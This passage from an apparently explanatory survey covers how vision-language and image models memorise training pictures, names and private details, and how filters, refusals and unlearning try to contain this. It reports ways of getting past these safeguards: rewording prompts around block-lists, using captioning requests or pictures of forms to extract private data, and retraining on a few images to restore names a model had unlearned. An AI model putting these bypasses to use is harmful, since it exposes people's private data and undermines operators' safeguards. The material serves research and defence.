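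Film studios and other copyright owners have a similar question about their own works. In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could name a film from a single frame. They chose 50 popular films from 2022 or earlier and 50 released in 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended. From each film they took 100 frames showing main characters and 40 harder ones showing landscapes, objects or minor characters.

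GPT-4o correctly named the film for 34% of the hard frames from the older films and 0.2% of those from the newer ones. The models had to write the title themselves because guessing can raise multiple-choice scores. When given four titles to choose from, GPT-4o picked the right one for 41% of the hard frames from films it could not have trained on.

The researchers also tested how well GPT-4o could do without having seen the films. Given only a written description of each hard frame from the older films, it named the film 13% of the time. Excluding the frames it identified this way reduced its score from 34% to 23%. Ten volunteers identified 19% of the hard frames from films they had seen and 2% from films they hadn't. Skilful guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's answers.

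This is good evidence that GPT-4o had trained on pictures from some of these films, but not that its training data contained the films themselves, since trailers, reviews and fan sites are full of stills. The models recognised films with higher box-office earnings more often, which fits either explanation because popular films have more stills and more copies online. The comparison with newer films is also weak, because a model can hardly name a film that nobody had announced when its training ended. The 0.2% therefore doesn't measure how well a model would do on a film it had only read about.

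Duarte and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen2-VL 7B, on about 500 frames, which was enough to make it answer "Copyrighted Content" instead of naming the Disney film *Moana*. The model then gave the same answer for 63% of the hard frames from *The Lion King* and 5% of those from *La La Land*, although neither film was in the fine-tuning data. The method hides titles, sometimes of the wrong films, but the researchers did not test whether it also removes the information from the model.

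### Why tests for single pictures fail

Early studies of image-reading models reported AUCs above 80% for detecting whether a particular photograph was in the training data. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were largely due to the choice of test pictures. One widely used set compared pictures from COCO, a research dataset collected before 2014, with pictures scraped from Flickr after 2024. A classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 99% using the pictures alone, without the model under test. *OpenLVLM-MIA* repeated this check with a different classifier and got 95%.

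Zhu and colleagues then compared two groups of pictures that had both been in the training data. A working membership test should have found no difference, but some tests separated the groups with AUCs as high as 91% because they were detecting differences in the pictures' date or source.

For a fair comparison, the researchers randomly split single datasets into pictures the models had trained on and pictures they had not. On COCO, no test reached an AUC of 60% for any of four families of models. *OpenLVLM-MIA* trained its own model entirely on public data to establish with certainty which of 6,000 closely matched pictures the model had seen. On these pictures, the tests' AUCs ranged from 41% to 53%. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen pictures, the tests identified at most 7.8% of the training pictures, compared with 5% for guessing.

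Access to the models' internal values helped little. Most of the classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained on them had AUCs below 65%. A model with 72 billion parameters was no easier to test than smaller ones.

Researchers continue to propose new membership inference attacks, such as *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* and *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025). The second uses only a model's text answers. The most useful check on such attacks is to test them on a random split of one dataset.

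These findings are consistent with the results on faces and films, because a membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular picture, while a name test checks whether it can identify a person. A model may have processed a given holiday photograph only once, among hundreds of millions of others, and changed very little as a result. But it may have processed thousands of captioned photographs of a well-known actor, each of which strengthened the link between face and name. Someone can then recover the actor's name easily without being able to tell which photographs the model learned it from.

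Results also depend on whether the tester knows the training text. Zhu and colleagues note that developers of recent models often replace web captions with better ones, so an outsider testing a photograph doesn't know the text the model trained on. In a name test, the name is both the training text and the answer. When the researchers fine-tuned a model for three passes and tested it with the exact training text, AUCs rose to between 75% and 79%. Without that text, AUCs were only 61% to 65% even after ten passes. The test with the exact text resembles Pinto and colleagues' experiments, in which the models had been fine-tuned on the documents and the researchers knew the exact questions.

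Low averages can also hide a few strongly memorised pictures. Suppose a test always detects the 1% of training pictures that a model has memorised best, but does no better than chance on the rest. The AUC would be 50.5%, too close to chance to tell apart with a few hundred pictures. Webster and Furon's method instead gives an answer only for the people whose names stand out most clearly.

Testing many pictures together makes a weak signal easier to detect. If each training picture raises a test's score by a tenth of the normal variation between pictures, the AUC is about 53% for a single picture and about 76% for the average score of 100 independent pictures. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of improvement when they averaged scores over sets of up to 100 pictures. A private person with one photograph online therefore has almost no chance of showing that a developer used it, but a photographer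 with a large portfolio has a reasonable chance if there are similar unused pictures to compare it with.

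## Filters and refusals placed around a model

Operators that find their model copying photographs or naming private people can rarely retrain it immediately, so they usually control what goes into the model and what comes out. Developers may also train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its parameters but is usually also meant to suppress an output. Most commercial services combine several of these measures.

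| Measure | What it checks or changes | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The user's text and uploaded pictures | A list of names, or a written policy |
| Prompt rewriting | The wording that reaches the generator | Instructions on what to leave out |
| Trained refusal | The model's own answer | Examples of questions to refuse |
| Altered generation | The steps that produce the picture | Access to the model's internals and a sign of memorisation |
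| Output check | The finished picture or text | Reference copies, or a classifier for the forbidden content |

### Prompt checks

The simplest prompt check is a block-list of names. It can miss a prompt that gives a description instead of a name, as happened with DALL·E 3 and Mario. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, refused prompts that named certain games and cartoons but still produced recognisable versions of them when the prompts were reworded.

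Newer services use a language model to judge the whole request. According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, the service does this and also examines uploaded pictures together with the prompt, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit.

The operator still has to decide whom and what to protect. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its general restrictions on pictures of public figures in ChatGPT with an opt-out, which requires a list of people who object. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI still blocked artists' names but allowed studios' styles.

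The rules for Sora 2 were stricter about people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the service would not make videos of public figures from text, and would block videos of other real people unless they had consented through a feature of the app. By March 2026, users could upload pictures of people after declaring that they had those people's consent (Digital Watch, *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*), but this safeguard depends on the user's honesty.

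None of these rules would obviously help the clothes model whose face Stable Diffusion produced from the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt", because the prompt contains no name and the person isn't a public figure.

### Prompt rewriting and negative prompts

Some services rewrite a prompt before it reaches the generator, either to avoid protected content or to make the people depicted more varied. To test the first use, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rewriting instructions from DALL·E 3 and sent the rewritten prompts to Playground v2.5. The prompt "Mario" became a long description of a video-game character with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

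Rewriting the prompts cut the number of recognisable characters from about 30 of 50 to 14. The rewriter removed the characters' names, but the prompts that failed contained more of the descriptive words that often appear with those names in LAION's captions than the prompts that worked.

The researchers then added a *negative prompt*, which describes what the picture should not show. The model makes an estimate for the negative prompt, and the guidance formula pushes the picture away from that estimate. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that were still recognisable.

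| Negative prompt | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The combination in the bottom row worked well, and the pictures still matched the general request, such as one for a cartoon mouse. With it, three other image generators produced no more than five recognisable characters, but a video generator still produced about 11.

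The generic phrase "copyrighted character" didn't help, so the operator has to know which character the generator is about to draw. He et al. supplied the right name for each test and assumed that a real service could work it out. This is harder when the prompt is "videogame, plumber" than when it is "Mario", and it is possible only for characters that somebody has thought to include.

### Trained refusals

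Developers teach vision-language models to refuse by training them on examples in which the right answer is a refusal. The models don't always refuse when the same request comes in another form. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o refused to repeat a social security number typed into the prompt but repeated it when it appeared in a picture of a form.

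Chen and colleagues tested several models with invented personal details. Requests to caption a picture or rephrase a sentence got past the safeguards of closed models more often than direct questions did. Some open-weight models showed the opposite pattern. LLaVA-1.6 disclosed an email address in response to up to 50% of direct questions but only 10% of captioning requests. A developer therefore can't test one kind of request and assume the others are safe. In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) also found failures with paraphrased questions, and these failures differed from model to model.

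Another approach is to clean the examples that teach a model how to describe people. In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Swetha and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4o replaced the answer with a refusal if the question asked for one of these attributes, and made the answer neutral if only the answer mentioned one. For example, "a young Asian man" reading a book became "a person". They then trained a model on the edited data.

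In a sample of 500 training examples, people found such details in 146, and GPT-4o had correctly removed them from 132 (90%). It also flagged 28 examples that needed no change. The resulting model scored at most 0.7 points below the original on four general tests with no people in them, and scored higher on two.

*Safe-LLaVA* edited the descriptions as well as the direct questions because a model can refuse a question and then reveal the answer in a description. The paper reports that GPT-4o refused every direct question about these attributes but revealed some of them in open-ended descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused fewer than 9% of the direct questions.

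Instructions alone mostly failed to stop four open-weight models from revealing such details, with average refusal rates between 0% and 30%. These rates are uncertain because AI judges decided what counted as a refusal. On one set of questions, one judge gave Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, a refusal rate of 2% and another gave it 30%.

*PrivMark* (2026) also takes about 4,400 pairs of descriptions and 4,500 pairs of answers and refusals from the edited data. The texts in each pair differ only in the biometric detail, so researchers can use them to find the direction in a model's internal values that separates disclosing that detail from withholding it, and then steer the model towards withholding it.

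A model that withholds a detail may still be able to see it. In *Beyond Output Suppression*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures that combined a face with an invented name, address or phone number. They measured the share of these details that two open-weight models disclosed, first in normal use and then when the models were given a partly written answer to complete.

| Model and training | Normal use | Completing an answer |
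|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, original | 79% | 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, trained to withhold | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained to withhold | 0% | 94% |

The training had made the models more likely to give a safe answer than to reveal private details, but they could still read those details just as well. The researchers confirmed this by examining the models' layers and finding that training had mainly changed how the last few represented the picture. Earlier layers had already picked up most of the private information.

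Cao and colleagues' alternative, VIPE, uses pairs of pictures that are identical except that one lacks the private details. It trains the model to represent both pictures nearly the same way. A third picture with ordinary text helps preserve the model's general reading ability. In the completion test, disclosure fell to 0.04% or less on similar pictures, and to 6% and 9% on a separate dataset.

VIPE goes further than a refusal by removing a model's ability to read personal details in a user's picture. The researchers did not test whether it also removes details the model memorised from its training data.

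### Changes to the generation process

An operator can change the calculation that leads an image generator to copy a memorised photograph. At each step of generation, the network gives each token of the prompt a weight, called *attention*, for each part of the picture. With prompts that reproduce memorised images, a few tokens often receive far more attention than the rest.

GUARD, the method in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, looks for tokens whose attention is more than about three standard deviations above the average for that prompt. It reduces their weight and makes another estimate of the noise. It then combines three estimates:

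new estimate = *u* + *s*(*w* − *u*) − *r*(*p* − *u*)

Here *u* is the estimate without the prompt, *p* is the estimate with the prompt, and *w* is the estimate with the prompt's suspicious tokens weakened. The number *s* sets the strength of the pull towards *w*, and *r* sets the strength of the push away from *p*, the estimate that leads to the memorised picture.

The same formula applies to estimates of the clean picture. In the earlier example of a pixel in the Lotz portrait, *u* was 0.50, *p* was 0.60, and ordinary guidance gave 1.25. If *w* were 0.52, with *s* = 7.5 and *r* = 1, GUARD would give 0.55, which no longer exaggerates the portrait.

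GUARD doesn't need a list of protected pictures. On prompts that made Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce near-exact copies, it cut the average SSCD score from 0.88 to 0.08. For template copies, the average fell only from 0.78 to 0.52, still above the 0.5 threshold that some researchers use to identify a copy. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, the average for template copies fell from 0.74 to 0.19. The main comparisons used only prompts already known to trigger copying, so they don't show how much GUARD would change ordinary pictures.

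### Output checks and false alarms

An output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. A copy detector such as SSCD compares the picture with stored descriptors of protected pictures. A classifier looks for a kind of content, such as nudity or a known character. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check whether the picture breaks its policies.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how well a prompt check and an image check work together. OpenAI made 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an AI grader judged that 685 of them did. The prompt check caught 77% of these, the image check caught 87%, and together they caught 96%, leaving 27. If the checks failed independently, both would miss about 3% of the rule-breaking pictures. The actual figure was 4%, so the second check helps nearly as much as an independent one would.

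In the service's "thinking" mode, the model turned more of the prompts into harmless pictures, and only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules. The checks caught 87.5% of those. In tests of the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5, between 1.1% and 1.4% of such prompts, depending on the version, led to an unsafe picture that the checks missed.

These tests cover subjects such as sexual content, violence and compromising pictures of real people. Neither card gives results for copyrighted characters or copies of training pictures, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to them.

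Copies are also much rarer in normal use than forbidden pictures are in these tests, so false alarms are a bigger problem. As an invented example, suppose a service makes 10 million pictures a day, of which 100 are near-copies of training pictures. Its detector catches 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other pictures.

The detector would miss 5 copies and wrongly block about 10,000 other pictures. Fewer than 1% of the blocked pictures would be copies. The operator could require a closer match before blocking, but would then miss more copies. It could also have people check the blocked pictures. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 84 hours of work a day. A large company could afford this, but few users would wait for the check.

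For comparison, OpenAI reports that Sora 2's output checks blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of harmless test content, depending on the category. Even 0.9% would mean about 90,000 wrongly blocked pictures a day in the invented example. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower, because test sets often include harmless content that resembles forbidden content.

Text filters also have difficulty with context. Cao and colleagues gave a model the same 11-digit number twice, once in a sum and once beside a man's portrait, where it could be a phone number. A rule-based filter deleted the number from the sum, so the model got the sum wrong. A filter based on a language model left the number beside the portrait, despite instructions to remove phone numbers. These are only two examples, and a stronger model might do better, but no filter that checks only the digits could get both right.

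### The case that filters are insufficient

The argument against relying on filters has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

A filter must hold a list or copy of whatever it protects. Nintendo can easily supply pictures of Mario, but a private person would have to give the operator the photograph, name or phone number they want to keep private, and would first have to suspect that the model had memorised it. The operator could store only a hash or descriptor, but a descriptor good enough to recognise someone's face is itself sensitive.

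This premise is weaker for copies of whole pictures, because the developer already has the training data. It could compute an SSCD descriptor for every training picture and block close matches without anyone having to apply. At 512 two-byte numbers each, descriptors for the 5.5 billion pictures in Re-LAION-5B would take up about 5.6 terabytes, a modest amount of storage. However, the detector is likely to raise more false alarms as it compares more pictures. A company that downloaded someone else's model may also not have the training data. The method would not work for names, because blocking every name in the training data would make an image-reading model nearly useless.

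A filter that looks for exact matches misses near-copies and paraphrases. Ippolito and colleagues showed this for text in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Their filter stopped a model from reproducing memorised passages word for word, but small changes to the prompt still made the model output them in slightly altered form. Image-copy detectors such as SSCD catch many altered copies but can miss blends of several images.

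The third premise is that anyone who holds the parameters can remove the filter. This is true of prompt and output checks, which are separate programs, and of GUARD, which is an optional way of running the generator. A trained refusal is harder to remove because it is in the parameters, but anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune them. Filters on open-weight models therefore cannot stop someone who wants the memorised content, although a filter that is on by default still protects people from accidental copies.

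The last premise is that the stored information remains and may come out later. Some of the best evidence comes from text-only tests. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three chat models on 200 email addresses from Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public during an investigation. They left out addresses that someone could guess from the employee's name.

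They then trained the models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries answers and receives a higher score for correct ones. The training data contained 1,052 factual questions, such as when a person was born, and no email addresses. The table shows the results before and after this training.

| Model | Addresses recalled, out of 200 | Real addresses listed without being given a name | Refusal rate |
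|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86% → 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 13% → 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 9% → 9% |

Practice at recalling obscure facts had apparently made it easier for the models to recall addresses they had memorised long before. They weren't just guessing more, since they never produced any of the 100 invented addresses that the researchers used as a check. A developer that measured only refusals and general ability would probably have missed this.

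The increase is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers report each model at the point in training where it recalled the most addresses. It also came mainly from better recall rather than fewer refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 9% of the requests to begin with, so most of its addresses had stayed hidden because the model rarely found the right one. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite a similar result for books, in which fine-tuning a model to expand plot summaries made it reproduce passages word for word from authors whose work wasn't in the fine-tuning data. They didn't test pictures, so it is an open question whether harmless further training would also make an image generator more likely to copy photographs.

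### What filters can do on a hosted service

A filter doesn't erase anything from a model, but many people who complain about a model mainly want it to stop showing their picture to strangers. On a hosted service, users can't remove the filter, and the operator can add a name or photograph to its blocklist within hours of a complaint. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that blocking particular characters may be easier for OpenAI than removing them from the training data afterwards.

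The measured reductions are also large. Rewriting and negative prompts cut recognisable characters from about 30 to 4, and OpenAI's two checks stopped all but 27 of 685 forbidden pictures. A determined user may still get through by trying hundreds of prompts, but most people won't try to. An ordinary user would see the clothes model's face through accidental copying, and a detector that covered the whole training set could prevent most of the harm from such copying without changing the model.

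An operator can relax a filter as quickly as it can tighten one. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, its head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from blanket refusals towards narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Such a change is reasonable because broad refusals also block satire, teaching and family photographs. But someone who relies on a filter to block a memorised photograph depends on the operator's current policy, and may not find out when it changes.

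## Unlearning in models that read images

Unlearning aims to remove the information that a filter leaves in the model. In image-reading and matching models, this is usually a link between a face and a name, or between a person and a private detail.

### Exact unlearning and sharding

*Exact unlearning* produces a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained without the forget set. Training involves chance, because the parameters start from random values and the software shuffles the data, so even two retrained models would differ slightly. The standard therefore compares probabilities. In the version given by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, the following must hold for every set *R* of possible results:

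Pr[retraining gives a result in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearning gives a result in *R*] + δ

The same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. Unlearning is exact when ε and δ are both 0. The formula closely resembles the one for differential privacy, so a model trained with a very strong differential privacy guarantee would nearly meet this standard without any unlearning.

Under this standard, an unlearned model can still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. If a model retrained without that data could guess a woman's job from her uniform, the unlearned model should be able to as well.

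Retraining meets the standard by definition, but it takes a lot of computation. For *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) trained matching models on about 400 million picture-caption pairs, which took about 65 hours on 128 H100 processors, or roughly 8,300 processor-hours. These models are small compared with other current models, and a developer would have to retrain for every new batch of deletion requests.

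Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster way to retrain in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the training data into separate *shards*, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete a photograph, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. Suppose training on 10 million pictures takes 1,000 processor-hours. With 20 shards of 500,000 pictures, retraining one model takes about 50. The other 19 models were not trained on the photograph, so retraining that one model removes its influence completely.

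Sharding saves much less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. Ten photographs scattered at random would fall in about 8 of the 20 shards on average, since 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8, and a hundred would affect nearly all of them. Putting all of one person's pictures in the same shard would help, but the developer would have to identify everyone in the data, as they would to protect whole people with differential privacy.

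Sharding also makes the models worse, probably most of all on rare subjects, because each one learns from a twentieth of the data. The operator then has to run all 20 models to get one answer. Each model may also memorise more, as Jayaraman and colleagues found for image-text matching models trained on smaller datasets.

Sharding is of little help for a model that has already trained on all its data together. Every picture may have affected any of the parameters, so the developer has no separate part to replace and would have to retrain the model from the beginning. However, a company that fine-tuned a model on customers' photographs and kept the earlier version can go back to that version and repeat only the fine-tuning, without one customer's pictures.

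### How the approximate methods work

Most research is therefore about *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing parameters and aims to get close to the retrained model. Usually the software minimises a combined loss:

total loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The number λ sets the weight of the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget term and in which parameters they change.

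**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer for a picture and question, the ordinary loss on the forget set is the average of −log *p*. Training normally lowers this loss, and gradient ascent raises it:

new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient of the forget-set loss

Here η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. This loss has no maximum and keeps rising as the answer becomes less likely. It is about 0.1 when *p* is 90%, 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. For a one-word answer, the push on that word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is strongest when the model has already stopped giving the answer. Each step also changes parameters that help the model name other people and write sentences.

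**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises −*L*(forget) + λ*L*(retain), where *L*(forget) and *L*(retain) are the losses on the two sets. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) used λ = 0.5. *KL minimisation* instead penalises the model for answering differently from the original model on the retain set.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) keeps the push from growing. It compares the probability of the unwanted answer under the current model with its probability under the original model. If *r* is the ratio of the two, the loss is:

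(2/β) × average of log(1 + *r*^β)

Each update is then the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight of 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). With β = 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely, but it never reaches zero.

**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets the model's internal values rather than its answers. At a chosen layer, it pushes the values for forget-set pictures towards a fixed random direction and keeps those for retain-set pictures close to their original values. Later layers then have little information from which to produce the name.

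Other methods change only the image encoder. HFRU, the most successful of these in the tests below, first trains the encoder with wrong labels for the people to be forgotten, so that their faces no longer lead to their names. It then uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for leaving out the forgotten name, still naming other people, and giving a sensible general description instead of an invented name. The language model stays the same, so it presumably retains everything it learned about these people from text.

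A developer can also change only selected parameters, using a mask *S* that is 1 for parameters that may change and 0 for the rest:

change in parameters = −η × *S* × gradient of the total loss

MMUnlearner estimates how much each parameter matters for the faces to be forgotten, for other faces and for knowledge from text. It changes the parameters that matter much more for the faces to be forgotten than for the other two. SLUG uses a similar comparison to pick one layer, then changes that layer using a single gradient calculation.

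The last group of methods intervenes at run time and leaves the parameters unchanged. One of these, *activation steering*, finds a direction *v* in the model's internal values that is associated with the unwanted knowledge. It subtracts a multiple of *v* whenever the model runs, so the values *h* become *h* − α*v*. Like GUARD, this only suppresses the knowledge, and anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the subtraction.

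Changing only the language model, which writes the answer, may not be enough to make an image-reading model unlearn something. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, tested this on two image-reading models with datasets of internet memes. The language model stopped giving the target answer to text questions, but the full model often gave it again when shown a picture. They got better results by preparing the language model before unlearning. Their software repeatedly runs trial unlearning on text, tests the full model on pictures, and adjusts the starting parameters so that the next attempt works better.

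### A test with ten celebrities

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of these methods on the same faces. It used the small image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and VGGFace2 photographs of ten public figures. The model was meant to forget three of them, the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne, and retain the other seven, who included Arsène Wenger and Benedict Cumberbatch.

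The researchers chose only people whom the model correctly named in more than 400 pictures, and used 500 pictures of each. They kept a fifth of the pictures for testing, 300 of the people the model was meant to forget and 700 of the others. They asked the model for the person's name in two wordings, and also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?"

The table gives results for the original model and seven of the 13 methods tested. "Forgot" means the model didn't name a person it was meant to forget, and "retained" means it correctly named one of the others. The original model already failed to name the three people in 22.7% of their test pictures, so that is the baseline for the forgetting scores.

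| Method | Forgot | Retained | Forgot (yes-or-no question) | Forgot (with a hint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.7% | 81.1% | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 99.7% | 4.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| RMU | 54.0% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 20.7% |
| RAZOR (image encoder) | 94.0% | 40.3% | 7.0% | 85.0% |
| HFRU (image encoder) | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
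| MMUnlearner (selected parameters) | 100% | 86.9% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SLUG (one layer) | 95.7% | 21.3% | 11.3% | 67.3% |

Gradient ascent erased what the model had learned about all three people, but also about everyone else. The model's average score on four general tests of image understanding fell too, from 59.9 to 46.6. This study's version of gradient difference did almost as badly, retaining 1.6%. However, Lin and colleagues describe it as further training on the retain set alone, so the result may not apply to the formula above.

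After unlearning with HFRU, the model named the person in only one of 300 pictures of people it was meant to forget, and in 694 of 700 pictures of the other seven people. It named those seven more often than the original model had because its training included naming them. Its general score hardly changed.

The yes-or-no questions separate the methods better than the naming questions do. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model never gave a forgotten person's name, but it still answered yes to the right name for 41% of the pictures. With RAZOR and SLUG, it answered yes for about nine in ten. However, the question always contained the right name, so a model that answers yes to everything would seem to recognise everyone, and some of these answers may not come from recognition.

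### Attempts to bring the names back

Lin and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten names in three ways. The first was to add a hint that described the person without naming them, such as "He is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams" for Ferguson. The hint helped most with SLUG and RMU, whose forgetting score fell from 54.0% to 20.7% for RMU. It made no difference to HFRU or MMUnlearner.

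A hint also makes guessing easier, and the original model named the three people more often when given one. Part of the drop for RMU may therefore come from better guessing based on a face the model could still partly recognise, which would still mean the face had not become meaningless to the model.

In the second test, the researchers retrained each unlearned model on some of the forget set, using the original model's answers as the correct ones. If they took these examples from the 1,200 training pictures of the three people, 1% is about 12 pictures. The table gives the share of test pictures for which the model still didn't name the person.

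| Method | Before retraining | 1% of the forget set | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.7% | 13.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| RAZOR | 94.0% | 21.7% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| HFRU | 99.7% | 84.3% | 92.0% | 3.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 54.7% |

Retraining on about a dozen pictures undid more than 80 percentage points of SLUG's forgetting. The pictures can't have taught the model three new faces that well, because the same amount of retraining had little effect on HFRU and almost none on MMUnlearner. SLUG must have left most of the information in place. The results at 25% are harder to interpret, since 300 labelled pictures might be enough to teach a model the three faces from scratch. A comparison with a model that had never seen them would settle this, but nobody has such a version of Qwen2.5-VL.

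MMUnlearner resisted retraining best on naming, and HFRU resisted it until the retraining used a quarter of the forget set. Neither resisted it well on the yes-or-no questions, where retraining on 1% of the set cut HFRU's forgetting score from 96.0% to 38.7% and MMUnlearner's from 59.0% to 25.0%.

This retraining provides evidence of what remains in the parameters, but it makes little sense as an attack, because someone with named photographs of Ferguson already knows what he looks like. It also shows a practical risk for open-weight models, since a company that fine-tunes one on sports photographs could accidentally restore a forgotten name.

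The third test retrained the models on 200 to 1,000 unrelated pictures from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Lin and colleagues conclude that this mainly harms the retained knowledge and doesn't bring back the forgotten names. That is true of most methods and of the longer retraining runs, but their full results include exceptions at 200 pictures. One is UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own earlier outputs but makes the unwanted answer less likely. After unlearning, the model had forgotten 99.7% of what it was meant to forget but retained only 2.7% of what it was meant to keep. After retraining on 200 unrelated pictures, it named the retained people in 97.1% of their pictures and the forgotten people in 27.3% of theirs. The unlearning had apparently disrupted the model's ability to name anyone, and a little ordinary training repaired it.

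The failures are more likely to apply to other people and models, because a method that can't hide three names in a small model is unlikely to work for thousands. HFRU's success is weaker evidence, partly because the researchers who tested it also developed it and simplified some details of the other methods to make the comparison uniform. They measured retention on new pictures of the same seven people used in HFRU's training, so it is unknown whether the model would still recognise someone else, such as another football manager. The general tests wouldn't show this either, since they don't involve naming people.

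The results also depend on three well-known men with hundreds of pictures each. If a private person appeared in just one captioned photograph, the model might never name them in an ordinary test, before or after unlearning, so this kind of test couldn't show whether anything had changed. Lin and colleagues didn't test the run-time methods, because retraining attacks need a model whose parameters the unlearning has changed.

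### What benchmarks count as forgetting a person

Most benchmarks use invented people, which avoids exposing anyone and lets researchers control what the model learns about them. Researchers first train a model on the invented profiles, then use an unlearning method to try to remove some of them. The definition of successful removal differs between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material for each person | A person counts as forgotten when |
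|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench | One picture, one question | The model no longer answers questions about the profile, with or without the picture |
| FIUBench | One face, 20 questions | It no longer answers questions about the face, and privacy attacks also fail |
| SALMUBench | At least 50 pictures, each captioned with a private detail | A matching model no longer links the face to the details |
| IDUnlearn-Bench | 24 pictures plus records and relationships | No route leads to the person, including indirect ones |

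*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) introduces FIUBench, which combines ordinary questions with membership inference and attempts to extract the private details. None of the four methods originally tested made the model forget the chosen people while keeping it useful. One method did much better when the membership test was left out, so the questions alone would have been misleading.

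SALMUBench comes closest to the exact standard because it includes a model retrained without the private data. Selvas-Sala and colleagues trained one image-caption matching model on 400 million ordinary pairs, and another on the same pairs plus about 60,000 pictures of 774 invented people. The captions for these people gave details such as a phone number, bank account number or blood type. The average similarity score between a picture and its private caption was 0.142 in the first model and 0.322 in the second. A perfect unlearning method would lower the second model's score to 0.142.

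Two recent methods, DELETE and CLIPErase, reduced the score for the pairs to be deleted to 0.022 and 0.023. They also left the model almost unable to pick the right caption out of 2,001, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one percentage point. But Selvas-Sala and colleagues had held back some pairs that nobody had asked to delete, including details about other invented people, and the scores for these also fell, from 0.321 to about 0.023. The methods had apparently removed the model's ability to link any face with this kind of detail, which is far more than was requested. A simple before-and-after test of the deleted pairs and ordinary photographs would have missed this.

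IDUnlearn-Bench is the broadest test of whether a model has forgotten someone. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people and asked four kinds of question about them. The model had to give a fact about a named or pictured person, name the person from a fact or document, say whether two items belonged to the same person, or work out an identity from relationships and other clues. The researchers then tried to make the model forget five of the people.

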